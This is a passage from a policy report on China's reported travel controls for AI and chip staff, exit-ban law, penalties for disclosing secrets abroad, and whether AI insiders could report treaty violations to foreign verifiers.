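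Amnesty International nevertheless relies on the right to leave in its letter asking the European Union to press China for meaningful judicial review of exit bans. Amnesty also cites a pledge in China's human rights plan for 2026–2030 to "prevent and rectify" unlawful restrictions on the movement of relatives of people involved in crimes. The pledge covers only restrictions that are already unlawful, so it would not help a relative whom a ministry had barred from leaving under Article 12 of the exit law.

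In a Chinese court, the engineer would have to rely mainly on domestic law. Article 3 of the exit law commits the state to protecting citizens' legitimate rights and interests in leaving and entering the country, but a ministry could argue that a person under a lawful ban has no legitimate right to leave.

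## Reports of travel controls on AI and other technology workers

Almost all the public evidence of travel controls at private Chinese AI companies comes from four reports by three American news organisations, published between February 2025 and September 2026. All four reports rely on anonymous sources. They describe restrictions that began as advice not to visit the United States and became a requirement to get official permission before going abroad, which now also covers some relatives. Many other outlets repeated these reports, and some added details that the original reporters do not appear to have had.

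### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. It cited people familiar with the matter.

According to a summary in The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities feared that Chinese experts might reveal confidential information about the country's progress in AI and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first term. People who travelled anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

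The instructions came from authorities in technology centres such as Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. They also applied to other sensitive industries, including robotics. Officials worried that American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences, and that some experts would move abroad permanently.

There was no formal ban, and an executive who ignored the advice would apparently have broken no law, but might have annoyed officials whose goodwill the company needed. Reporting a trip before and after resembles what secret-related personnel must do. The large difference is that these executives did not need permission.

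### Passports at DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous worldwide after releasing its R1 model in January 2025. That March, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported on the company in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that its executives had barred some staff who developed AI models from traveling abroad freely. Two other people said the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

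The claim about passports comes from the same report. According to NDTV's summary, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The aim was to prevent leaks of information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", a phrase quoted in a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev as *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

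The number of staff affected was unclear, but it cannot have been large. DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

It was also unclear who had ordered the restrictions. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government took the passports, then that High-Flyer did. The second account is better supported because The Information's sources attributed the travel restrictions to company executives. Still, provincial officials were already deciding which investors could meet those executives, and they could easily have suggested controls on staff too.

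An employee's claim under the Labour Contract Law for the return of a passport would be much less likely to succeed if officials had told High-Flyer to keep it.

### Official approval at private companies

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) contains the opening of the report, and ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) reproduces the report at length.

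The people affected needed approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. Bloomberg's sources did not name these authorities or say how many people had to seek approval. The people officials had already informed included start-up founders, researchers and executives.

Officials were adding people to a list based on how important they judged each person to the country, not only on seniority or employer. A fairly junior engineer with rare knowledge of how to train large models could therefore be listed when a more senior manager in the same company's advertising business was not. Bloomberg could not establish which roles officials might add or how far down the hierarchy they would go.

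According to the report, some engineers at private companies had for some time been required to report their travel plans to the authorities, but did not necessarily need approval. They might now have to wait for approval before travelling abroad.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Ghosh (2026) noted the same day, in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg's sources said the restrictions were not necessarily connected with Manus, the start-up whose co-founders China had reportedly barred from leaving.

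Bloomberg saw a risk that the controls would make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Engineers who wanted an international career might leave before they became important enough to be put on the list. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, had made a related point to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that month, saying that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks". Fortune quoted the remark in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

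### Whether other AI companies hold passports

In the text of Bloomberg's May report that ThePrint published, the only organisations that hold passports are state-owned enterprises, which keep those of senior executives and Communist Party officials. The report did not say that DeepSeek or any other private AI company was collecting passports. Nusca's summary for Fortune likewise described only an approval requirement for AI staff.

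The claim about other companies comes from The Next Web, which wrote that top researchers were being asked to surrender their passports to their employers and presented this as a Bloomberg finding. The Next Web seems to have merged Bloomberg's report with the older one about DeepSeek. Its stated reason for the practice, possible access to state or commercial secrets, closely matches The Information's wording from 2025, and it dates the DeepSeek case to "earlier this year", which would be 2026.

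The Next Web also wrote that controls had grown from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers. It gave no source for that figure, and Bloomberg had described the scope as unclear. The Next Web may have had its own information, but it did not claim to. The evidence for passport custody at private AI companies is therefore one report about one company, and Bloomberg's May report does not indicate whether High-Flyer still holds the passports.

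A smaller exaggeration appears in the Globe and Mail article that ChinaTechNews republished as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*. It says Beijing reportedly "prevented" senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, and links to the Reuters story about Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's sources said that people needed approval, but did not say how often officials refused it.

### Spouses and children

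On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work officials considered critical to national security. These relatives needed Beijing's approval to go abroad, even for a short trip, according to a Ukrainian summary by Internetua, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

Government agencies had recently begun explaining the wider restrictions to well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. Two sources said the agencies had already told several specialists to get clearance for their relatives' trips. The authorities planned to add more people to the list over time.

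Huang Xinhui (黃馨慧, 2026) of Taiwan's Newtalk explained in *怕都跑去美國？* that the new rule is not a general ban on travel, and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. Some other reports left out this uncertainty. For example, Do Hyun-jung (도현정, 2026) of South Korea's Herald Business wrote in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* that the measure extends to the immediate families of the people who already needed approval, which suggests that it covers all of those families.

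Wu Cishan (吳賜山, 2026), also of Newtalk, reported speculation in *愈管愈寬！* that officials would justify the family rule as protection for relatives but really wanted to stop whole families from fleeing. That motive is plausible, because someone is less likely to defect if a spouse and child have to stay behind. But Wu attributes the idea to outside observers, not to Bloomberg's sources.

Wu's article of 1 October retells the September report, which, as of early December 2026, appears to be the latest original reporting on travel controls for AI staff.

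#### Chip executives and older groups

The September report also covered the chip industry, whereas Bloomberg's May report had concerned only AI staff. Agencies told some key people in both AI and semiconductors that their relatives needed prior approval, according to Jung Seung-pil (정승필, 2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화*. The executives presumably need approval too, since controlling a chip executive's child but not the executive would make little sense.

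This evidence covers executives. It does not show that ordinary chip engineers face the same rule or that chip companies hold their passports. The 2025 advice to robotics executives was milder because it did not require approval.

University researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies have faced travel restrictions for years. Do and Wu both say the restrictions sometimes affected relatives too. In 2026, officials began applying a similar system to people at private companies, many of whom had never worked for the state.

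### How reliable the reports are

The reports partly support one another. Three newsrooms found broadly similar restrictions over 19 months, and some details match. For example, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that AI leaders were to tell officials about their trips, and Bloomberg's sources described a similar duty a year later. Order 841 also shows that Beijing wants to use exit controls to protect technology.

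None of the accounts cites a written notice, an approval form or a named person who had to apply, which is their main weakness. Bloomberg is also the only original source for the approval requirement and its extension to families. The many articles in English, Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian that repeat its findings do not make them more certain. The companies' silence proves little, since a Chinese company would have good reason not to discuss such a policy with a foreign reporter whether or not it existed.

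Some leading people at private AI companies likely need official permission to travel. The report of DeepSeek holding employees' passports in early 2025 is plausible but less certain, because it comes from a single newsroom and may be out of date. The number of people under either kind of control is unknown and could be anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand.

### Evidence that AI staff can still travel

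Researchers who need approval to travel may still travel often. A talk in Singapore by a researcher from a listed company would show that officials allow some trips, but not that the researcher was free to go without asking. Better evidence against the reports would be a leading researcher at Alibaba or DeepSeek who travelled without permission and had no trouble on returning, or a company travel policy that required no official approval.

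In one analysis of DeepSeek researchers, described by The Decoder, 15 of the 201 people in the dataset were working at American institutions at the time. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek's researchers move freely. The company had only about 130 employees in March 2025, so the dataset probably included former staff or outside collaborators. The 15 may well have been in the United States before the restrictions began, or never have worked under them.

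The same analysis found that 49 of the researchers had experience in the United States, and only seven of them stayed there long term. About 40% went from China to the United States and back. These moves took place before the reported approval requirement, so a low number of Chinese AI researchers abroad today would not by itself show that the controls are working.

Channel NewsAsia's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) was more optimistic. Citing Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, it suggested that elite researchers, founders and executives might still have the contacts and resources to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs became less mobile. Bloomberg's reports suggest the opposite for China, because founders and leading researchers are the people officials put on the list. Money and contacts help with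 a foreign visa but are less useful when a person's own government has to approve the trip. The article covered obstacles in general, including visa rules and export controls, so it may be right about mobility between the two countries but miss the effect of this one policy.

### The legal basis for each restriction

None of the four reports names the law behind the restrictions, at least in the accounts available in English, Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from the rules described in earlier sections.

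| Report | Requirement | Who reportedly imposed it | Basis that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | Avoid the United States and report trips | Authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang | Informal pressure |
| The Information, March 2025 | Hand over passports and seek approval to travel | DeepSeek executives and High-Flyer | A condition of employment, of doubtful legality |
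| Bloomberg, May 2026 | Get official approval before going abroad | Unnamed government agencies | Informal pressure, with an exit ban as the threat behind it |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Get official approval for relatives' trips | Unnamed government agencies | Informal pressure, with an exit ban as the threat behind it |

Secret-related status could explain the travel controls in the May 2026 report, because Article 45 of the State Secrets Law also requires approval from unnamed "relevant departments", but the reported selection process differs from the one in the law. Under the law, an employer designates certain posts as secret-related, and people acquire the status by filling them. Bloomberg's sources described government agencies picking out individuals for their importance to the country. The agencies could have told companies to designate those people's posts as secret-related,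 but the sources did not say so.

The people on Bloomberg's list may leave if officials agree, so the approval requirement is not quite an exit ban either. Officials could still use the threat of a ban to make people apply. If a central department had invoked the national-security ground in the 2012 exit law, border officers could turn back a founder who tried to leave without applying.

The list also resembles the register of staff that state employers send to the exit-entry police. If officials have quietly extended that system to private AI companies, they could refuse a listed person a new passport without collecting the current one. This is speculation, but such an extension would explain why Bloomberg's sources spoke of a list.

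Order 841 cannot be the basis for the May restrictions because it was not yet in force. Wu presents it as the legal basis for the later tightening. The dates allow this, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the person has broken a rule. For example, a founder's teenage child who wants to take a week's holiday in Thailand has not breached export controls.

Secrecy law does not explain the family rule either, because marrying someone in a secret-related post does not make a person secret-related personnel. A company cannot impose a condition of employment on an employee's spouse, although it can put pressure on the employee. The national-security ground in the 2012 law is the only written power that seems broad enough to cover relatives, and officers appear to have used it against relatives in the Yu Wensheng case.

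Informal pressure may be enough in most cases, because a founder who needs official support for a share listing or a new data centre is unlikely to question the legal basis for requiring approval for personal travel.

### What would show secret-related status

None of these reports shows that anyone has formally designated AI staff at a private company as secret-related personnel. The closest is the headline of *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), in the newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily). It refers to the families of "涉密人員", the legal term for such personnel, but the newspaper's summary describes these personnel only as top AI talent, founders and company heads. The headline writer probably used the term loosely for people who know sensitive information.

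The reason reportedly given at DeepSeek, that leaked information "could" be a state secret, does not show it either.

Documents could settle whether AI workers are classed as secret-related personnel. The most direct evidence would be a company form that designates an AI post as secret-related and gives its grade, or a secrecy pledge signed by the person in that post. A notice setting a cooling-off period under the State Secrets Law for a departing engineer would be nearly as good. A court or labour arbitration ruling could also mention the status, which the Xi'an rocket institute raised in its dispute with the researcher Zhang. A rule that only requires approval for travel would not be enough, because universities apply such rules to staff without access to secrets.

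The absence of these documents from press reports is only weak evidence that no designations exist. Companies have no reason to publish their personnel forms, and an engineer who showed one to a foreign journalist could get into serious trouble.

Some people on Bloomberg's list may also be secret-related because of separate government work. The Decoder reported that local governments had begun building DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so an agency can install one without hiring the company or showing its engineers anything secret. A classified contract between DeepSeek and a state organ would be much stronger evidence that engineers are secret-related, but only for those who worked on it.

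## Penalties for disclosing information to a foreign body

An engineer can commit a serious crime by talking to a foreign verifier without ever leaving China, since a message or an upload is enough. The gravest charges concern state secrets and "intelligence", a category that includes unclassified information. The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) sets these penalties for the offences most likely to apply:

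| Offence | Ordinary and minor cases | Most serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad (Article 111) | Up to 5 years in minor cases, otherwise 5 to 10 years | 10 years to life, or death |
| Espionage (Article 110) | 3 to 10 years in minor cases, otherwise 10 years to life | Death |
| Leaking state secrets (Article 398) | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Supplying commercial secrets abroad (Article 219a) | A fine, with or without up to 5 years in prison | A fine and at least 5 years |
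| Infringing commercial secrets (Article 219) | A fine, with or without up to 3 years in prison | A fine and 3 to 10 years |

### Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad

Article 111 fits the engineer's case best. It applies to anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for an organisation, institution or individual outside China. Prosecutors don't have to show that the recipient was hostile or paid for the material. An engineer who took no money and acted out of concern about AI safety could still be guilty, though a court might consider the motive in sentencing.

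The sentence depends largely on how secret the material was and how many items the person supplied. The thresholds come from the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), which took effect in January 2001 and appears to be still in force:

- One or two items at the secret level, or intelligence, normally count as a minor case, with up to five years in prison.
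- One or two highly secret items, or at least three at the secret level, bring five to ten years.
- A single top-secret item, or at least three highly secret ones, brings ten years to life.

Serious damage to national security or interests can move a case into a higher sentencing band, whatever the classification level of the material. Courts can impose the death penalty only in the top band, when the harm to the state and the people is extremely serious or the circumstances are extremely grave. They can also confiscate the person's property.

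The Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not be public under the relevant rules. The size of an undeclared AI training run may be ordinary, unclassified business information, but if it showed that China was breaking an international agreement, a prosecutor could easily argue that it bore on national interests. An engineer who disclosed it would then face charges under the same article as someone who had passed on a classified file, probably in the lowest sentencing band unless the authorities found serious damage.

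The Chinese scholars Li Xin and Shi Shangeng argue in *The Legislative Mechanism of Criminal Law of Intelligence Crime in China and its Improvement* (2024) that the Criminal Law leaves the meaning of "intelligence", a central element of the offence, unclear. They propose dividing it into state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information. That would be clearer, but the offence could then cover much of what an AI company keeps confidential.

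### Espionage

Espionage under Article 110 has a higher minimum sentence, but it requires joining an espionage organisation, accepting a task from it or its agent, or pointing out bombing targets to an enemy. Accepting a task is enough, so prosecutors do not need to show that the person passed on any secret.

An international inspection body is not an espionage organisation in the ordinary sense, but under the State Council's 2017 rules for the Counter-Espionage Law, made under an earlier version of that law, the national state security authority confirms which organisations and agents qualify. An agent can be anyone an espionage organisation directs, commissions or funds to carry out activities that endanger China's national security.

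If an inspector on loan from a foreign intelligence service asked the engineer to photograph a server room, Chinese investigators could treat the inspector as an agent and the request as a task. If the engineer did not know where the inspector had come from, they could contest the espionage charge on that ground. An engineer who volunteered information to a body with no links to foreign intelligence would have a much stronger defense against an espionage charge, but no obvious defense against a charge under Article 111.

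### Leaking state secrets to anyone

Article 398 of the Criminal Law punishes officials who break the State Secrets Law by disclosing state secrets, deliberately or through negligence, if the circumstances are serious. The offence does not require a foreign recipient, and the article's second paragraph extends it to people who are not officials. An engineer who gave a classified test report to a Chinese journalist could face this charge, as could one who lost a laptop containing the report.

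The Supreme People's Court also applies Article 398 to people who publish state secrets on the internet. Sending them online to a recipient abroad falls under Article 111. Oddly, an engineer who posted a top-secret file publicly would therefore face at most seven years, while one who sent it privately to a foreign verifier would face at least ten. A prosecutor could try to bring the public post under Article 111 by arguing that the engineer posted the file to supply it to a foreign verifier.

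### Commercial secrets

Disclosing information that is only a commercial secret can still be a crime. Article 219 of the Criminal Law covers breach of a duty of confidentiality, theft and hacking if the circumstances are serious. Article 219a covers theft, spying, unlawful purchase and unlawful supply for a recipient abroad, and its basic offence doesn't require serious circumstances.

China IP Law Update, a legal blog, notes that Article 219a states no upper limit for its longer prison term, but the general rules of Chinese criminal law normally cap a fixed term for a single offence at 15 years. The blog also compares Article 219a with the US Economic Espionage Act, which requires a beneficiary linked to a foreign government. Article 219a covers any foreign beneficiary, so an engineer could not avoid the charge by showing that the verifier was independent of every government.

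An engineer who improperly took model weights and gave them to a verifier might still face penalties, even though the verifier would have no commercial use for them. When someone obtains a secret by theft or similar means, courts can measure the owner's loss by a reasonable licence fee even if nobody used the secret, according to China Daily's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold*. That fee could be very large for the weights of a leading model.

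Prosecutions for commercial-secret crimes are fairly uncommon for a country of China's size. Prosecutors accepted 488 cases between 2023 and June 2026, about 140 a year, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP calls for synergy in trade secret protection to safeguard genuine innovation* (2026). But disclosing evidence that the government was breaking a treaty would attract far more official attention than an ordinary dispute between companies.

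### Unclassified documents and the Counter-Espionage Law

China's legislature widened the definition of espionage in 2023. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) now includes stealing or illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" for any overseas body or individual. A person in China is covered if they collude with the recipient. The law does not define collusion, but arranging with a verifier what to send and how to send it would probably qualify.

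The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin, written mainly for American companies, researchers and journalists, that the ambiguous wording could make any document or data relevant to Chinese national security (NCSC 2023). The warning describes the text fairly, but the supply must still be illegal, and it is hard to see how handing over a published research paper could be. The change is also smaller for an engineer than it looks, because criminal courts have been able to punish the supply of unclassified intelligence since 2001, and that already covers most non-public information a verifier would want.

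The wider definition makes the most difference in cases that fall short of a crime. In these cases, Article 54 of the Counterespionage Law allows the state security authorities to warn a person or detain them for up to 15 days, and to fine them up to 50,000 yuan. If the person gained at least 50,000 yuan, the fine is one to five times the gain. The authorities can impose these penalties without a criminal trial, though the person can request a hearing beforehand. The person can apply for administrative reconsideration within 60 days of the penalty and, if still dissatisfied, sue within 15 days of receiving the reconsideration decision.

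The same penalties apply to people who knowingly help. If the engineer's sister lent a laptop knowing what it was for, she could be detained too. Colleagues must report espionage they discover, and those who refuse to give evidence about someone else's espionage crime during an investigation risk up to ten days in detention.

Investigators can also examine phones and computers and search people and premises to find out what someone sent, with approval from a state security chief at city level or above. They can question a person for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases where detention or a criminal charge is possible. A provincial state security organ can have an espionage suspect stopped at the border, which adds to the grounds for exit bans in the exit law and Order 841.

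Article 55 allows a lighter penalty, or none, for people who turn themselves in or perform "meritorious service", which in Chinese criminal practice commonly includes informing on others. Anyone the engineer has involved therefore has a reason to go to the authorities first.

### Appraisal after a leak

Under Article 53 of the State Secrets Law, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides whether leaked material was a state secret and, if so, at what level. Local investigators and courts request this decision from the provincial administration, while central ones request it from the national administration.

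Article 63 of the implementing regulations gives the administration 30 days from accepting the application, and its head can approve one 30-day extension. Time spent consulting experts doesn't count toward the deadline. If the administration accepted a case about a training run on 1 June, the extended deadline would be 31 July, but consulting experts on whether the logs revealed a secret method could push it back by weeks or months.

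The administration also appraises whether unclassified material is intelligence and, in cases under the Counter-Espionage Law, organises an assessment of the harm. One agency can therefore decide the material's category and produce much of the evidence on how severe the sentence should be. The law and the regulations give defendants no way to request an appraisal or challenge its result, although a defence lawyer could dispute the appraisal in court.

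An engineer who honestly believed the material was unclassified may still be convicted of supplying state secrets. The Supreme People's Court applies Article 111 to unmarked material if the person knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. The missing label is useful evidence for the defence, but a signed secrecy pledge or a briefing on the project would count against the engineer. The reason for contacting the verifier would too, because someone who thinks a training run is important enough to report as a treaty violation will struggle to argue that it had nothing to do with national interests.

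An appraisal can also change the sentence sharply. Suppose the engineer sends a project plan marked highly secret and two unmarked files (a training log and a chip order). If only the plan is a state secret, the normal range is five to ten years. If the secrecy administration also rates the other two files as highly secret, and the court counts all three files separately, the range becomes ten years to life.

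### Recent cases

Official accounts of four cases appeared between July and November 2026. None describes an engineer or researcher whom a court had sentenced, and none concerns AI. The state is the only source for each case. The secrecy and security authorities publish such accounts as warnings and choose the details for that purpose.

The case closest to that of an AI engineer involves an outsourced technician who maintained an experimental database for a research institute. According to the Ministry of State Security's *Outsourced Worker Caught After Passing Core Data to Spies* (外包人员下载核心数据提供给间谍被抓, 2026), a foreign intelligence service tempted the technician with money or other benefits, and the technician downloaded a large amount of core research data by remote access and sent it abroad. State security officers caught the technician, and the institute's responsible staff were also held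 to account. The ministry gave no name, date, charge or sentence.

In August the ministry described the case of Zhang, a key employee of a military trading company who had studied abroad. According to a state television report, *Key Employee of a Military Company Targeted* (军工企业骨干遭围猎, 2026), Zhang first translated technical documents for a foreign diplomat, earning a few hundred dollars, and later gave two countries' intelligence services information about arms deals. Zhang had reportedly confessed, but the case was still under way and the report mentioned no charge.

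Two other accounts do report the sentences imposed. Ma, a ministry official, was sentenced to death for espionage after passing documents for years to a foreign intelligence service that had recruited Ma during a posting abroad. The court found that Ma had supplied 26 items classified as highly secret and nine classified as secret, and had received more than a million yuan. Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) republished these details from a government secrecy outlet on 23 November, without giving a trial date. In October, China National Radio's website (央广网, 2026) carried a ministry account of a person sentenced to ten years in prison for leaking information to someone they knew was a spy. The account does not identify the person's job or the charge.

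Ma's case suggests that the death penalty does not require top-secret material, since the court's reported count included none. But the case is weak evidence of what would happen to the engineer, because Ma was paid and worked for an intelligence service for years, while the engineer would be making a single unpaid report to treaty inspectors. None of these accounts shows how a court would treat such a report.

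### Whether a treaty inspection body is a foreign body

An AI agreement's inspection body would probably still count as foreign under Article 111 even if China joined the agreement. The Chinese term, 境外, means outside the border and applies whether the recipient is friendly or hostile. Article 111 has no exception for international organisations that China belongs to. A body headquartered in Geneva would be outside the border even if China had a seat on its board.

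A foreign body's office in Beijing would probably still count as overseas. The 2017 rules treat the branches and representative offices that overseas organisations set up in China as overseas bodies, and people living in China without Chinese nationality as overseas individuals. The rules interpret the Counter-Espionage Law, but a criminal court would probably read "overseas" the same way. It is less clear whether a joint inspection centre that China established under its own law, with Chinese staff, would count as overseas.

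The engineer's better argument is that the disclosure was not illegal, since Article 111 punishes only illegal supply. An agreement that China had joined might entitle the inspectors to the figure the engineer gave them. But a right to receive information from the Chinese government is different from a right to receive it from any Chinese citizen. Unless the agreement expressly protected private reports and Chinese law gave effect to that protection, a court would most likely find that the engineer had bypassed the authorised channel.

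### Authorised disclosure and official publication

Only organs and units covered by the State Secrets Law can use the authorised channel. Article 37 requires them to follow state rules when they provide secrets to recipients abroad or to organisations those recipients have set up in China. The implementing regulations require a review and assessment, a confidentiality agreement and supervision of how the secrets are protected. An AI company with a classified contract might therefore be able to show inspectors a secret test report after a review. An engineer at the company could not start that process alone, and the inspectors might be reluctant to sign a confidentiality agreement that stopped them from sharing their findings with other member states.

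Nobody may carry or send a document or device containing state secrets out of the country without separate approval from the competent department. Top-secret items may not leave the country unless state rules provide otherwise.

Under Article 20, when an organ or unit decides to publish a matter that it had itself made secret, official publication declassifies that matter. If the company had classified the size of a training run and later published the figure in a technical report, the engineer could repeat it to a verifier. If a ministry had made the figure secret, however, the company could not declassify it by publishing it.

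A leak does not count as official publication, so the figure could stay secret even after a foreign newspaper had printed it. An engineer who confirmed it would still be giving the verifier new information, because the verifier would then have an insider's word that the newspaper was right.

### No exception for reporting a treaty violation

The State Secrets Law and its regulations, the Counter-Espionage Law and the criminal offences above contain no exception for someone who tells a foreign body that China is breaking a treaty. Existing protections for people who report wrongdoing apply to reports made to Chinese authorities. The secrecy administration must protect citizens who report suspected breaches of secrecy, and Article 52 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets people complain about abuses by state security officers to higher authorities or prosecutors. The exception for commercial secrets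 also seems to cover only reports to Chinese bodies.

The engineer could also argue that the information should never have been secret, since the secrecy administration must ensure that improper classifications are corrected. But an individual employee cannot start the formal procedure for disputing a classification. While a dispute is pending, organs and units must protect the material at the highest level that any side claims.

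## Whether an AI insider could reach foreign verifiers

China's travel controls and criminal penalties support a pessimistic argument about AI insiders, the current and former workers with direct knowledge of a developer's training runs, models, tests or computing facilities:

1. The best-informed insiders are under at least one travel control.
2. The controls stop these people from travelling or reveal their trips to the authorities.
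3. Every other way of reaching a foreign verifier is closed or too dangerous.
4. Verifiers therefore cannot rely on insiders coming to them.

The conclusion is about whether verifiers can rely on insiders, so one engineer who reached Geneva with good evidence would not refute it. To rely on insiders, verifiers need a fair chance that someone will come forward whenever there is a serious violation.

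Four hypothetical people can test the premises. They all know something about the same undeclared training run at a private Chinese AI company.

- The **lead researcher** is on the list of people who reportedly need official approval to go abroad.
- The **junior engineer** is not on the list and still has a passport.
- The **former employee** left a secret-related post six months ago and has a two-year cooling-off period.
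- The **posted worker** has been at the company's Singapore office since last year.

### Who would know about a violation

A large training run has many potential witnesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reports that among papers on Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3's has 199 authors, Qwen3's names 177 contributors, and Kimi K2's has 168 authors.

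Many people outside the research team would also know something useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), includes among them the workers who build, guard and maintain data centres, the suppliers of chips and energy, and finance and procurement staff. Officials reportedly choose people for the approval list by their importance to the country, so few of these workers are likely to be on it. The first premise is therefore probably true of those who know the most, but not of everyone who knows something useful.

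The lead researcher knows the purpose and size of the run and probably who approved it. The junior engineer knows when their part of the job started and how many chips it used, but may not know what the company declared to the verifiers. The former employee knew nearly as much as the lead researcher, but that knowledge is six months old. The posted worker may know little about a run in China, especially since the employer decides whom to send abroad.

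Evidence from other industries gives the first premise some support. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. If AI whistleblowers are similar, they will tend to come from the ranks that officials are more likely to put on a list. However, nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, and the cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers.

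The premise will also become stronger as companies automate their research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer people would then see a violation, and most of them would be managers and senior researchers.

The number of witnesses also depends on what the agreement forbids. Breaking a cap on large training runs takes thousands of chips and many staff, while breaking a ban on certain kinds of research may take very few of either. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. A few researchers could do such work, and officials could put all of them on the list.

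### Whether the controls stop the four people

The lead researcher has to tell officials about a trip before making it. They may well approve travel to a conference in Singapore, but nobody has reported how often they refuse. If they approved it, they would know where the researcher was and when, and could ask about the trip afterwards. If the reported family rule applies, the researcher's spouse and children also need approval, and a request for the whole family to leave together would attract attention. The second premise holds for this researcher, mainly because the controls reveal the trip to officials.

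The junior engineer can probably just leave China. Neither of the first two premises applies unless the company collects passports from all its staff or an authority has imposed an exit ban. Under Order 841, border officers may ask about the reason for the trip, but a week's holiday in Singapore looks like millions of other trips.

The second premise holds for the former employee during the cooling-off period. Most people who leave private AI companies probably don't have one.

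Exit controls cannot stop the posted worker from meeting a verifier in Singapore. But if the authorities learned of the meeting and judged it unlawful, the worker could face an exit ban or prosecution on returning to China. If the worker stayed abroad, the authorities could still exert pressure through relatives in China. Order 837's limits on sending engineers abroad may also keep the best-informed staff in the country.

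The second premise therefore fails for the junior engineer and the posted worker. Their deterrent is the criminal law, which applies wherever they meet the verifier. The pessimistic argument depends more on the third premise than on the travel controls.

### Travel, remote contact and interviews in China

A verifier needs insiders because other sources leave gaps. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is but not what its chips are computing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An insider can supply that information if the verifier has some way to check the account.

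| Channel | What stands in the way | How a verifier could check the account |
|---|---|---|
| Travel abroad | Exit approval, passport custody, cooling-off periods and exit bans, then prosecution on return | Long and repeated questioning, and comparison with China's declarations |
| Remote contact | Surveillance, searches of devices, and criminal or administrative penalties | Comparison with other evidence, or an inspection that follows up the tip |
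| Interviews by inspectors in China | Secrecy law unless the agreement changes it, and pressure on staff before and after | The same narrow questions to many people, and comparison of their answers |

**Travel** gives the verifier the best testimony, because inspectors can question the witness for days, confirm the witness's identity and ask again about inconsistencies. But the danger to the witness grows when the verifier uses the information. If only six people knew the run's start date, a public accusation that mentioned it would give Chinese investigators six suspects. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which may keep quiet about a violation because disclosing it could reveal their sources. The verifier could instead use the testimony only to decide where to inspect, which protects the witness better but requires a right to inspect.

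**Remote contact** avoids the exit controls and is open to all four people, but the criminal penalties still apply. Researchers disagree about how safe such a channel could be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance and consider whistleblower programmes highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues are less confident about the technology, because the usual ways of securing internet messages do not protect people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers are already compromised.

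A remote report is also hard to check. The verifier may not know who sent it, and the sender cannot easily answer follow-up questions. A message naming a building and a date may still justify an inspection, but on its own it would be weak evidence for accusing a government of cheating.

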